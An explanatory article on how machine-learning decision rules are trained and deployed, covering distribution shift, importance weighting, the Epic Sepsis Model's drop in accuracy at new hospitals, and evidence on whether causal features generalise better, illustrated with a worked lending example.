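# Training and deployment in machine-learning decision systems: how learned correlations carry over to new people, and what follows for fairness

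## How a decision rule is trained and then put to use

Machine-learning decision systems estimate something unknown about a person from records of earlier people, and an organisation then acts on the estimate. Banks use them to decide who gets a loan, employers to sort job applications, and courts to judge whether a defendant will turn up for trial. The idea is much older than computers. In 1693 Edmond Halley tabulated births and deaths in a small town to estimate how long people live. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) describes how such estimates were used to price investments that paid a yearly sum for life. The buyers were necessarily different people from those whose deaths Halley had counted.

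In training, an algorithm (a step-by-step procedure that a computer carries out) adjusts the numbers inside a model so that its outputs fit recorded past cases. This adjustment is all that "learning" means. In deployment, the organisation runs the trained model on new cases, and the outputs affect what happens to people. *10 Misunderstandings About Machine Learning*, a guide from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), contrasts machine learning with expert systems, an older kind of AI in which people write the rules themselves. In machine learning, the rules come from correlations in the training data, so they depend heavily on which data are used.

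### Fitting a model to past loans

Suppose a lender has records of 10,000 loans that have ended. For each borrower, the lender knows one fact from the time of the application, which is whether that person had ever missed a bill. This fact is the feature, X. The lender also knows the outcome of each loan, which is the label, Y, with 1 for a default and 0 for a loan repaid. Real lenders record many more features, but one is enough to show the mechanism.

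| Borrowers | Loans | Defaulted | Repaid | Share defaulting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had missed a bill | 2,000 | 600 | 1,400 | 30% |
| Had not missed a bill | 8,000 | 400 | 7,600 | 5% |
| All | 10,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |

The bottom right figure, 10%, is the base rate of default. The correlation is the gap between the two figures above it. Default was six times as common among people who had missed a bill as among those who had not.

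To turn the table into a model, the lender needs a way of scoring how wrong an estimate is, which practitioners call a loss function. A common choice is the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome. Training then means searching for the function f that makes the average loss over the n past cases as small as possible:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(f(x_i)-y_i\right)^2$$

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls this average the empirical risk and calls the search empirical risk minimisation. Here there are only two numbers to find. If the model gives everyone with a missed bill the same estimate r, their total loss is 600(1 − r)² + 1,400r², which is smallest at r = 0.30. The same calculation for everyone else gives 0.05. The best-fitting estimates are therefore the default shares in the table, which is why Barocas and colleagues describe the ideal score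 as a "statistical lookup table". Using the missed bill reduces the average loss modestly, from 0.090 when every borrower is given the same 10% estimate to 0.080.

A lookup table stops working once there are many features. Thirty yes-or-no facts about a borrower allow more than a billion combinations, and 10,000 loans can cover only a tiny fraction of them. The builder therefore picks a family of functions, such as weighted sums of the features or neural networks, and the algorithm searches that family for the best fit. It often does this by taking one past case at a time and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error on it. For a combination of facts that no past borrower had, the estimate depends partly on which family the builder picked.

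### From a score to a decision

The model's estimate for a case is that case's score. The lender has to add a threshold and an action to turn the score into a decision. For example, it might refuse anyone who scores 20% or more, so an applicant with a score of 30% would be refused. The model, threshold and action together make up the decision rule.

Barocas and colleagues show that the best threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. A 20% threshold would be right if a default loses the lender four times what a repaid loan earns. The expected gain and loss then cancel out at a 20% chance of default, and above that the lender can expect to lose money. If the two mistakes cost the same, the right threshold would be 50%, and this lender would refuse nobody.

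On the 10,000 past loans, the rule flags 2,000 people for refusal. Of these, 600 defaulted (true positives) and 1,400 repaid (false positives). The rule therefore catches 600 of the 1,000 defaulters, a true positive rate of 60%, and wrongly flags 1,400 of the 9,000 who repaid, a false positive rate of about 16%. It is right about 8,200 people, or 82%, whereas lending to everyone would have been right about 90%. But accuracy weights both mistakes equally, and a default costs this lender more than refusing someone who would have repaid. If a repaid loan counts as 1 and a default as −4, lending to everyone earns 5,000 and the rule earns 6,000.

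Before using the rule, the lender freezes it, so the two estimates and the threshold stay the same as new applicants come in. As AEPD points out, a deployed model learns no new correlations from the data it processes unless someone trains it further. (Search engines and online advertising systems are often retrained continuously.) A new applicant with a missed bill gets a score of 30% because 600 out of 2,000 other people defaulted.

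### What a held-out test measures

A model can fit its records closely and still be useless for anyone else. Barocas and colleagues imagine a running coach who notices that the slower runners in one group happen to wear red sneakers, and then picks a team by sneaker colour. The pattern was a coincidence and will not appear in the next group. Fitting a model to coincidences in one dataset is called overfitting.

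The standard protection is to keep some past cases out of training and measure the model's error on those. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls splitting the data the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. It only works if the builders don't use the held-out cases while developing the model. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the Netflix prize, a contest to build the most accurate prediction model from a public dataset. Netflix judged the entries on a second dataset that it kept secret. If the teams had been able to see it, they could have tried one model after another until one happened to fit.

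In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) set out three conditions under which a model's average error on held-out test cases is a valid measure of its expected error on new cases. The test cases must be independent of the model, there must be enough of them, and they must be drawn independently from the same fixed distribution as the new cases.

The test set must be large enough to limit the effect of chance. Suppose the lender had kept back another 1,000 loans for testing, 200 of them to people with a missed bill. Even if the true default rate in that group is 30%, chance alone will put the rate in the test set outside the range of about 24% to 36% one time in twenty. A larger test set would narrow that range.

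More data does not cure a failure of the condition about the distribution. A distribution, in this sense, is a list of how common each combination of feature and label is. Call the one behind the lender's records P and the one behind its future applicants Q. The test set estimates

$$\sum_{x,y} P(x,y)\,\text{loss}(f(x),y)$$

while the lender wants to know the same sum with Q in place of P. If P and Q are the same, the test gives the right answer on average, which is the case that the University of Edinburgh's *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models*, a set of lecture notes, describes as an unbiased estimate. If they differ, the test is a good measurement of the wrong quantity. Getting from one distribution to another, according to the online textbook chapter Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization*, takes strong assumptions about how the two are related.

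Random splitting cannot reveal the problem, because both parts come from the same data. Suppose all the lender's loans date from good years, and a recession then raises the default rate among people who had never missed a bill from 5% to 10%. In the held-out loans from the good years, the default rate for this group will still be 5%. Any such difference between training data and later cases is called distribution shift, and there are several kinds.

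A harder test uses cases from after the training period. *CredWise* (2026), which describes a system for assessing credit risk, trained its model on loans from 2007 to 2016, used loans from 2017 for validation, and kept those from 2018 for the final test. Accuracy was 64.0% on the 2017 loans and 65.4% on the 2018 loans. In 2018 the model flagged 65% of the loans that defaulted, and 26% of the loans it flagged did default, which is not far from the invented lender's 60% and 30%. This is better evidence than a random split would give, because the test loans are later than the training loans. But it covers only the change from one year to the next, and a deployed model is used on cases that come after its test year.

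Often an organisation cannot check whether a learned relationship holds for new cases, at least when it needs to. *Learning about Markets from Models* (2026) uses data from a hiring platform with 8,119 applications, at three firms, for which the outcome (whether the worker stayed) is known. The platform's production records hold another 172,242 applications with complete assessment answers but no outcomes, about 21 times as many as can be used to test the relationship. The paper states that its results apply to this larger group only if the relationship continues to hold there.

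How safely one can assume that future cases will resemble past ones depends on the subject. Kleinberg and colleagues find it plausible that past credit card applicants are a guide to future ones, but much less plausible that past presidential elections are a guide to the next, since there are few of them and the politics keeps changing. Even for credit, American regulation requires some lenders to check that their systems still predict well. Under Regulation B, from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a lender may use age as a predictive factor only in a scoring system that meets certain standards. The data must come from people who applied within a reasonable preceding period, and the lender must revalidate the system periodically and adjust it if it stops predicting well. The regulation sets no fixed interval for revalidation, but it makes each lender responsible for validating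 the system on its own data, even if it bought the system from someone else.

### The trainer and the screener

Kleinberg and colleagues argue that a case like the lender's involves two algorithms, although people speak of "the algorithm". The trainer uses past data to produce the screener, which takes one applicant's characteristics and returns a prediction. The invented lender's screener is only a pair of numbers, and nearly everything worth arguing about happened before it was produced.

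People choose the label, the sample and the features that the trainer uses. The lender chose default as its label, but could have chosen late payment or profit. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a police force that wants to hire good officers. Some past officers were good at making arrests and others at building rapport with the community, and a trainer set to predict arrests will rank highly the applicants likely to make many. The lender's sample of 10,000 records covers only people to whom it lent, so the records don't show directly how the applicants it turned away would have done. Past decisions of this kind can also carry old prejudices into the data. The lender collected only one feature, and the algorithm can select only from what its builders collected and allowed.

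People mostly do not choose the weight each feature gets. If left-handed officers did as well as right-handed ones in the past data, handedness drops out of the model, whatever the programmer thinks of left-handers. This is why Kleinberg and colleagues hold that the screener cannot do "literally anything", and that it adds no bias beyond what came in through the trainer. They also want the law to require organisations to store the training data and both algorithms, so that an outside expert can rerun the training and see what a different label or sample would have produced.

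I think they are right about where the score comes from, but a score is only part of a decision rule.

The threshold and the action are also human choices, made after training, when the lender puts the screener to use. With the same two estimates, the lender could refuse people at 20%, refuse nobody and charge a higher rate above 20%, or ask for a guarantor. An audit of the trainer also doesn't show whether the people now applying resemble the people in the records.

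### Three questions about a rule in use

Once the lender starts rejecting applicants, three questions are easy to confuse. The first is whether the correlation still holds, so that about 30% of new applicants with a missed bill would default, and about 5% of the rest. The second is whether the rule is still accurate, and the third is whether it is fair to use it.

The answers can differ. Suppose that half of the new applicants have missed a bill, compared with a fifth of the old borrowers, and that the default rates stay at 30% for people who have missed a bill and 5% for everyone else. The correlation still holds, but the rule's accuracy falls from 82% to 62.5% because the lender now refuses half of the applicants, and 70% of those it refuses would have repaid. Or suppose that the share with a missed bill stays at a fifth, but their default rate drops to 25%. The learned estimate is now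 wrong, but the lender has no reason to change any decision, since 25% is still above the threshold.

The rule is not fair just because the 30% is correct or because the rule makes money. An applicant who would have repaid can accept both points and still object that the lender refused her because of what other people did.

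## How new populations differ from the training data

Whether the lender's two estimates still hold depends on what has changed between the old borrowers and the new applicants. The joint distribution P(X,Y), which covers features and labels together, factors in two ways:

$$P(X,Y)=P(X)\,P(Y\mid X)=P(Y)\,P(X\mid Y)$$

For the lender, P(X) is the share of applicants who have missed a bill, and P(Y|X) is the default rate among those who have and among those who haven't. The model learned these default rates in training. In the other factoring, P(Y) is the base rate of default, and P(X|Y) is how common missed bills are among defaulters and among people who repay.

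Researchers classify shifts by which factor changes and which stays fixed. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) sets out the usual scheme, although it uses the name "prior probability shift" for label shift. ("Covariate" is a statistician's word for a feature.)

| Name | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $P(X)$ | $P(Y\mid X)$ |
| Label shift | $P(Y)$ | $P(X\mid Y)$ |
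| Concept shift | $P(Y\mid X)$ | $P(X)$ |

### Three new populations for the lender

The next table applies the frozen rule to three invented groups of new applicants. The default rates include refused applicants, counted by whether they would have defaulted if the lender had accepted them.

| | Old borrowers | Covariate shift | Label shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a bill, so refused | 20% | 40% | 24.4% | 20% |
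| Default rate, everyone | 10% | 15% | 20% | 10% |
| Default rate, missed a bill | 30% | 30% | 49.1% | 10% |
| Default rate, no missed bill | 5% | 5% | 10.6% | 10% |
| Defaulters who had missed a bill | 60% | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| Repayers who had missed a bill | 15.6% | 32.9% | 15.6% | 20% |
| Accuracy of the rule | 82% | 69% | 79.6% | 74% |

In the covariate shift, the lender advertises to a new audience, and 4,000 out of 10,000 applicants have missed a bill. Of those 4,000, 1,200 would default, as would 300 of the other 6,000. Refusals double to 40%, and the default rate among applicants rises from 10% to 15%. Both estimates are still exactly right, and the default rate among accepted applicants is still 5%. Accuracy falls to 69%, for the same reason as when half of the applicants had missed a bill.

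In the label shift, the default rate doubles to 20%, but defaulters and repayers look the same as before, so 60% of defaulters and 15.6% of repayers have missed a bill. With 1,200 defaulters and 1,244 repayers among the people who have missed a bill, their true risk is about 49%, and the risk for everyone else is about 10.6%. The frozen model still gives 30% and 5%. The lender's decisions happen to stay the same, since 49% is above the 20% threshold and 10.6% is below it. But the lender expects 5% of its loans to default, and about twice as many do. A lender that set interest rates from the scores would charge too little.

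In the concept shift, a computer fault at a billing company scrambles its records. A fifth of applicants still show a missed bill, but they are now a random fifth, so the default rate is 10% both among the people the lender refuses and among those it accepts. If a repaid loan still earns 1 and a default costs 4, the lender earns 4,000 on 10,000 applicants by using the model and would earn 5,000 by lending to everyone.

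### Different uses of the same words

Authors use these terms differently. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) applies "concept shift" to any change in a conditional distribution. Taken literally, that includes the lender's label shift, since the default rate given a missed bill rose from 30% to 49%. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) uses the term only when both P(Y|X) and P(X|Y) change, which excludes the lender's label shift.

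A more serious conflict concerns the definition of label shift. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) defines it as a change in P(Y) while P(Y|X) stays the same. The lender's first population counts as label shift under that definition, because its base rate rose from 10% to 15%, but the second does not. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues were already trying to settle the vocabulary in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (2012). Readers have to check what an author holds fixed when using the term "label shift", because the remedy depends on it.

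### Importance weighting

The usual remedy for covariate shift is importance weighting, which Guo (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, traces to a paper by Shimodaira from 2000. The lender gives each old record a weight of Q(x)/P(x), the feature's share among new applicants divided by its share among old borrowers. The average loss on the weighted records is then

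$$\sum_{x,y} P(x,y)\,\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\,\text{loss}(f(x),y)=\sum_{x,y} Q(x)\,P(y\mid x)\,\text{loss}(f(x),y)$$

If P(y|x) is the same in both populations, the right-hand side is the error on the new applicants. To calculate it, the lender needs the new applicants' features but not their outcomes.

In the covariate shift, each borrower with a missed bill gets a weight of 40/20 = 2, and everyone else gets 60/80 = 0.75. The 2,000 old borrowers with a missed bill now count as 4,000, with 1,200 defaults, and the other 8,000 count as 6,000, with 300 defaults. The weighted records give a default rate of 15% and an accuracy of 69%, which are both correct for the new applicants.

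The weights do not change the two estimates, because they were already right. *Clustered random forests with correlated data for optimal estimation and inference* (2025) describes this as a general result for independent observations. Reweighting can improve a model only if the model is too simple to fit the true relationship. If the lender had to give everyone the same estimate, it would arrive at 10% from the old records and 15% from the weighted ones, and 15% is more accurate for the new applicants.

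The method does not correct the concept shift. The share of borrowers with a missed bill is 20% before and after, so every weight is 1. Other weights would not help either, because the default rate among the old borrowers with a missed bill is 30% whatever weight that group gets. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* concludes that any solution to concept shift has to include a later round of learning, possibly from new labelled cases.

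Even under covariate shift, the method can fail in practice. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 old borrowers were self-employed, and a fifth of new applicants are. Each of those 50 gets a weight of 40, so one more or one fewer default among them changes the estimated default rate by 0.4 percentage points. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) warns of this instability in finite samples and notes that the best strength of correction depends on things the user doesn't know, such as how severe the shift is. A common compromise is to raise the weights to a power below 1. A power of one half would cut the weight of 40 to about 6, which makes the estimate steadier but leaves some of the bias. If none of the old borrowers were self-employed, the method would have no data on self-employed people to reweight.

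### What a lender can detect before outcomes arrive

Loans take years to end, so the lender would like to detect a shift from the applications alone. It can track the share of applicants with a missed bill. A jump from 20% to 40% would be obvious. A rise from 20% to 24.4% could be chance among 200 applicants but is very unlikely to be chance among 1,000. In the concept shift this share doesn't change, so the lender can't detect the shift from applications, however many it receives.

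Detecting a change is also easier than interpreting it. Tasche (2023) points out that different joint distributions can match the same unlabelled features perfectly, so the new base rate cannot be determined without further assumptions. In the lender's case, if 40% of applicants have missed a bill, the default rate would be 15% under covariate shift but 55% under label shift.

Once the lender commits to label shift, it can recover the new base rate without any new labels. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, start from a pneumonia model trained when 0.1% of patients had the disease. One January it flags 5% of patients, and the clinic wants to know the real rate. Under label shift, the model's true and false positive rates carry over, because they depend only on what sick and healthy patients look like. For the lender, with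 q as the unknown base rate, this gives

$$\text{share flagged}=0.60\,q+0.156\,(1-q)$$

A flagged share of 24.4% gives q = 20%, which is correct. The lender can then reweight its old records by label, counting each defaulter twice and each repayer 0.89 times, and retrain to get 49% and 10.6%. This method works even if the model is inaccurate or uncalibrated, as long as its true and false positive rates differ. If they were equal, the flagged share would be the same for every value of q.

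The choice between the two assumptions usually depends on beliefs about cause and effect. Lipton and colleagues explain that label shift suits cases where the label causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms, and covariate shift suits cases where the features cause the label. The lender's case doesn't fit either neatly, because an unstable income could cause both the missed bill and the default.

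Early outcomes are of limited help in distinguishing the label shift from the concept shift, because they come only from people the lender accepted. Their default rate rises from 5% to 10.6% in the label shift and to 10% in the concept shift. To see directly that a missed bill no longer predicts default, the lender would have to lend to some of the people its rule refuses.

### Evidence from tables of real cases

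Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, made the first large comparison of how models perform on new groups using tabular data, the rows and columns that lenders and hospitals keep. For each of 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks, they trained models on some groups, then tested them on held-out cases from the same groups and on cases from a different one. They called the difference in accuracy the shift gap. With well-tuned standard models, the gap ranged from 1.25 percentage points for predicting income in a new region to 34.5 for predicting whether pupils at new schools would answer their next question correctly. It was 22.6 points for predicting repayment of home equity loans in a group with a different outside risk estimate.

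Gardner and colleagues then compared 19 training methods, many of them designed to resist shift. Methods that were more accurate on familiar groups also tended to be more accurate on new ones (a correlation of 0.81). No method closed the gap in accuracy between familiar and new groups, and those that narrowed it were generally less accurate on the familiar groups and no more accurate on the new ones.

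The size of the gap correlated with the change in the base rate (0.71). Both can change while learned relationships still hold, so the correlation doesn't show that those relationships broke down. Gardner and colleagues used "label shift" for any change in P(Y), and acknowledged in a footnote that this stretches the term. Their definition would include the lender's covariate shift, in which the base rate rose by half and accuracy fell 13 points although both estimates were still correct. The benchmark also can't show how common such gaps are, because its builders kept only datasets that had one.

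Later work has concentrated on change over time, which affects every deployed model. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) collected eight industrial datasets, one of them on loan default, and tested models both on randomly chosen cases and on cases from a later period. They concluded that random test sets can overstate performance. The ranking of methods also changed, with XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees, losing some of its lead over neural networks on the later cases. They also found that at least 53 datasets in older benchmarks probably drift over time, and that only 15 of those had the dates needed to check.

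The best use of the most recent data is less clear. Developers usually hold back part of the data from fitting and use it to choose between versions of a model. In TabReD, this part was the latest data before the test period. Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, kept the same test period but chose the held-back cases at random. The models did better on the test cases, though less consistently. One reason was that training could now include the newest cases, which most resemble future ones.

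Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026), in *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, found a problem with this approach when datasets are very large. They trained models on between 10,000 and about ten million cases from each of eight tasks. More data usually improved results on shifted cases. But when they chose between models using cases from the training period, increasing the data beyond roughly a million cases sometimes improved results for that period and worsened them for later ones. This happened, for example, with neural networks that predicted flight delays, which were trained on flights from 2016 to 2022 and tested on flights from 2024. Choosing between models on 2023 flights mostly prevented it. The two findings are compatible, since TabReD's samples contain at most about 600,000 cases, but they support opposite uses of the newest data. For a large lender, the second finding is more worrying,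 because adding data can improve the held-out score while making the model worse for next year's applicants.

### A frozen model in new hospitals

The Epic Sepsis Model is a well-known case of a fixed rule that didn't perform as advertised at new hospitals. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and treatment works best when it starts early. Epic Systems, which sells hospital record software, built the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of American hospitals then used it with the same weights.

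Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model on nearly 40,000 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring would give 0.5. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model raised alerts on nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of the patients it flagged went on to have sepsis. It missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

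A different rate of sepsis at Michigan can't by itself explain the drop in AUC. Under pure label shift, sick and healthy patients would score as they did before, so the AUC would not change. The whole drop can't be attributed to new patients either, because the Michigan team also changed the label. Epic had counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and had dated the onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official American ones and excluded scores from after a clinician had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis and its timing differently.

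The timing matters because some of the model's inputs, such as orders for antibiotics, were signs that a doctor already suspected sepsis. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* describes a later evaluation in which the model's reported success rate fell from 87% to 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% on data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. Such a correlation can carry over to a new hospital and still be of little use there, because the doctors already suspect sepsis when the alert appears.

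The patient population also seems to affect performance. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. Across published validations, the model's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

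*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared sepsis alerts in the three weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The rise was a possible sign that the model had become less accurate, but alert counts can't confirm that without data on patient outcomes, and the study did not measure accuracy. Many of the extra alerts may have been correct, because hospitals had cancelled routine surgery and the remaining patients were sicker. Meanwhile, the University of Michigan switched off the alerts after nurses complained that there were too many.

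In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each hospital system can tune on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The new version had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, and did better at every site. Because all four sites had tuned the new version, the study can't show how much of the improvement came from local data and how much from a better design.

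The alert threshold still didn't carry over from one health system to another. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to alert at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare, in Atlanta, at 37. With thresholds set this way, between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged at each site had sepsis.

At Mass General Brigham, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, trained the second version of the model on local patients from early 2023 and ran it on 198,494 encounters in 2024. Clinicians never saw the scores, so the alerts could not influence who received a diagnosis. They found no drift in performance over the study period of about six months. But the AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used as the label, and the base rate ranged from 1.2% to 2.9%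 across those definitions.

By Epic's count in August 2025, 95 health care organisations were using the second version, and more than 100 were still using the first.

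## Do causal correlations carry over better than others?

Antibiotic orders helped Epic's model predict sepsis, but they don't cause it. A natural response is to build models only from features that cause the outcome. The hope is that causes work the same way in every hospital or region, so correlations that come from them should carry over when others don't.

Many features that help predict an outcome do not cause it. Past smoking is a causal feature for diabetes because it raises the risk of the disease. High blood pressure is an anti-causal feature, meaning the outcome affects it, since diabetes makes high blood pressure more likely. Other features are confounded, meaning they share a cause with the outcome, often one that nobody recorded. For example, health insurance from an employer predicts a high income because a person's job affects both.

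The lender's correlation between missed bills and default could be causal or confounded, but not anti-causal, because the lender records the missed bill before the loan begins. Late fees might leave a borrower with less money to repay the loan, or an unstable income might lead to both the missed bill and the default. The difference matters when conditions change. Suppose 10,000 new applicants are like the old borrowers, except that an automatic payment scheme has prevented missed bills for a random 1,000 of the 2,000 people who would have had one. If missed bills cause the extra defaults, those 1,000 people now default at 5%, like everyone else with a clean record, and both of the lender's estimates stay correct. If unstable income is the cause, they still default at 30% but now count as people who never missed a bill, so the default rate in that group rises from 5% to 7.8%.

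### The argument for causal features

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, set out the formal argument before testing it. It has three premises:

- The mechanism that produces the outcome from its direct causes is the same in both populations.
- The records include all of those direct causes.
- The populations differ only because something has changed the features from outside, by any amount, without acting directly on the outcome.

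Write the outcome as Y = f(Z) + ε, where Z stands for the direct causes and ε for chance variation that averages zero. An outside change then sets the features to new values. A clinic might treat all its patients for high blood pressure, for example, so that a normal reading no longer helps to show who has diabetes. After such a change, the features carry no information about ε, and the average squared error of any rule g in the new population Q is

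$$E_Q\left[(Y-g(X))^2\right]=\operatorname{Var}(\varepsilon)+E_Q\left[(f(Z)-g(X))^2\right]$$

Chance variation adds the same amount to every rule's error, and the causal rule f makes the other error term zero. Any other rule disagrees with f for some combinations of features, and an outside change could make those combinations common. The causal rule therefore has the lowest worst-case error.

This protection reduces accuracy when the change is small. Suppose the causes alone predict an outcome with an average squared error of 1. The records also contain an effect of the outcome, equal to the outcome plus random error with a variance of 0.25, and a model that uses both the causes and this effect has an average squared error of 0.2. If the effect is recorded s units too high for everyone in the new population, the fuller model's error becomes 0.2 + 0.64s². It remains more accurate than the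 causal model until s exceeds about 1.1, more than twice the random error's standard deviation of 0.5.

### A test on 16 tasks

Nastl and Hardt compared causal and ordinary models on 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Fourteen of the tasks came from TableShift, a benchmark by Gardner and colleagues. Each dataset covers several domains, which are groups such as regions, schools or types of insurance. The new domain was New England for predicting income and the American South for predicting who votes.

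They sorted the features using published research and, for the intensive care data, advice from a doctor. They counted a feature as causal only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects the feature. A wider "arguably causal" set added features that plausibly affect the outcome and features where the effect runs both ways. For diabetes, this set included body mass index, because obesity raises the risk of the disease and insulin treatment can increase weight. Of the 25 diabetes features, 4 were causal, 17 were in the wider set (including those 4), and 6 were anti-causal.

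For each set of features, Nastl and Hardt trained models with between 12 and 23 methods, trying 50 settings of each and picking the best on held-out cases from the training domain. They then measured accuracy on further cases from that domain and on cases from the new domain, which they had not used for training or selection. The main comparison involved about 42,000 models.

In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature performed better than models that used only causal features, both in the training domain and in the new one, although some of the differences were within the margin of error. In seven tasks, the causal models did little more than predict the more common outcome for everyone.

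The causal models were less accurate and, with one exception, no more stable. In seven tasks, they lost significantly more accuracy in the new domain than models with all features did. The exception was predicting deaths in hospital, where the causal model again gave everyone the same prediction.

The results for anti-causal features are the most surprising, because these are the features the theory gives the clearest reason to avoid. In the five tasks that had such features, models trained on them alone did no better in the training domain than giving everyone the same prediction, and in two of those tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. Yet adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks.

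Some methods look for stable relationships without anyone having to name the causes. Invariant prediction compares several training domains and looks for features whose relationship with the outcome is the same in all of them. A well-known version, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), looks for a way of combining the features so that the same final classifier is best in every training domain. Nastl and Hardt tried five such methods on the eight tasks that had enough training domains, and none improved on ordinary models with the arguably causal features. They also tried algorithms that infer causes from patterns of correlation, but these usually found none. One listed the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, when it is more plausibly a result.

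Some features may have been sorted wrongly, so Nastl and Hardt removed causal features one at a time and also tried 500 random subsets of features per task. Almost none of these smaller sets did better than the full set. The exceptions were all in the task of predicting whether pupils at new schools would answer a question correctly, where leaving out the skill the question tested improved accuracy. But that skill clearly affects whether a pupil gets the answer right, so this exception doesn't favour causal features either.

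### Why the theorem didn't help

Nastl and Hardt point out that none of this refutes the theorem, but they argue that data of this kind rarely satisfy its assumptions. For deaths in intensive care, their causal set was age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight, out of 7,491 recorded features. Those five don't cover everything that determines whether a patient dies. Mechanisms can also differ from place to place. Smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but helped much less in California.

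In simulations where Nastl and Hardt controlled how the data changed, using all features gave the best accuracy in almost every case. Using only causal features was more accurate only when the change was large and confined to the anti-causal features.

They also suggest that using all the features might work because a flexible model trained on them may come close to the best possible predictor, which under covariate shift is the same in every domain.

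The study is stronger evidence against relying on short lists of features that are certain to be causes than against causal reasoning in general. The arguably causal features better fit the assumption that the records include all direct causes. In 15 of the 16 tasks, models that used these features lost about as much accuracy in the new domain as models that used all the features.

### Hidden causes

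Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Shift Happens* that causal correlations can fail to carry over because of hidden causes that affect both the features and the outcome. If a hidden cause is stronger in one population than in another, the features, the base rate and the relationship between them can all change at once. The causal rule is then no longer guaranteed to hold in the new population, because one of the causes is missing from the records.

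In their simulated example, the outcome rises with a feature in every population, but a model trained on the pooled data learns that it falls. This reversal is known as Simpson's paradox. To see how it can happen, suppose a lender wants to predict how much money applicants have left at the end of the month and knows their incomes but not their living costs.

| | Monthly income of three residents | Living costs (not recorded) | Money left over |
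|---|---|---|---|
| City A | $2,000, $2,200, $2,400 | $1,200 | $800, $1,000, $1,200 |
| City B | $3,000, $3,200, $3,400 | $2,600 | $400, $600, $800 |

Within each city, someone who earns $100 more has $100 more left over. But employers in the expensive city pay higher wages, so the best-fitting straight line through all six people slopes downward, with about $27 less left over for each additional $100 of income. Income is a cause of how much people have left over, so restricting the model to causal features would not correct the error.

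Adding the average income in each person's city does correct it. The model then fits all six people exactly, with the right effect of income:

$$\text{left over}=\text{income}-1.4\times\text{city average}+\$1{,}880$$

The city average stands in for living costs but doesn't itself take money from anyone, so the formula will work in a third city only if costs follow wages in the same way there. Reddy and colleagues found a similar result in their simulation. Summary statistics for each population, such as the feature's average, recovered the right direction, and adding another feature that tracked the hidden cause improved the predictions more. IRM and two other methods designed to handle shift learned the wrong direction.

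They also prove a general version of the point. Let E be the population a person comes from, and let I(Y; E | X) measure how much knowing E would add to a prediction of Y for someone who already knows the features X. Under their assumptions, adding features W that carry information about the hidden cause gives

$$I(Y;E\mid X,W)<I(Y;E\mid X)$$

The relationship between features and outcome differs less between populations once the model has the extra features. This would explain some of what Nastl and Hardt saw when they removed non-causal features one at a time. Accuracy in the new domain fell significantly when they removed the survey year or a person's marital status from an income model, or the hospital's identity from a sepsis model. These features could all carry information about unrecorded conditions.

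Reddy and colleagues also found that XGBoost's average accuracy in new domains was 69.9% with the causal features, 76.7% with the arguably causal features and 77.0% with all features. Most of the gain came from including uncertain causes. For three of the five methods they tried, including an ordinary neural network, accuracy was slightly higher with the arguably causal features than with all features. These averages come from randomly chosen settings, so they are weaker evidence about the best achievable models than Nastl and Hardt's tuned results.

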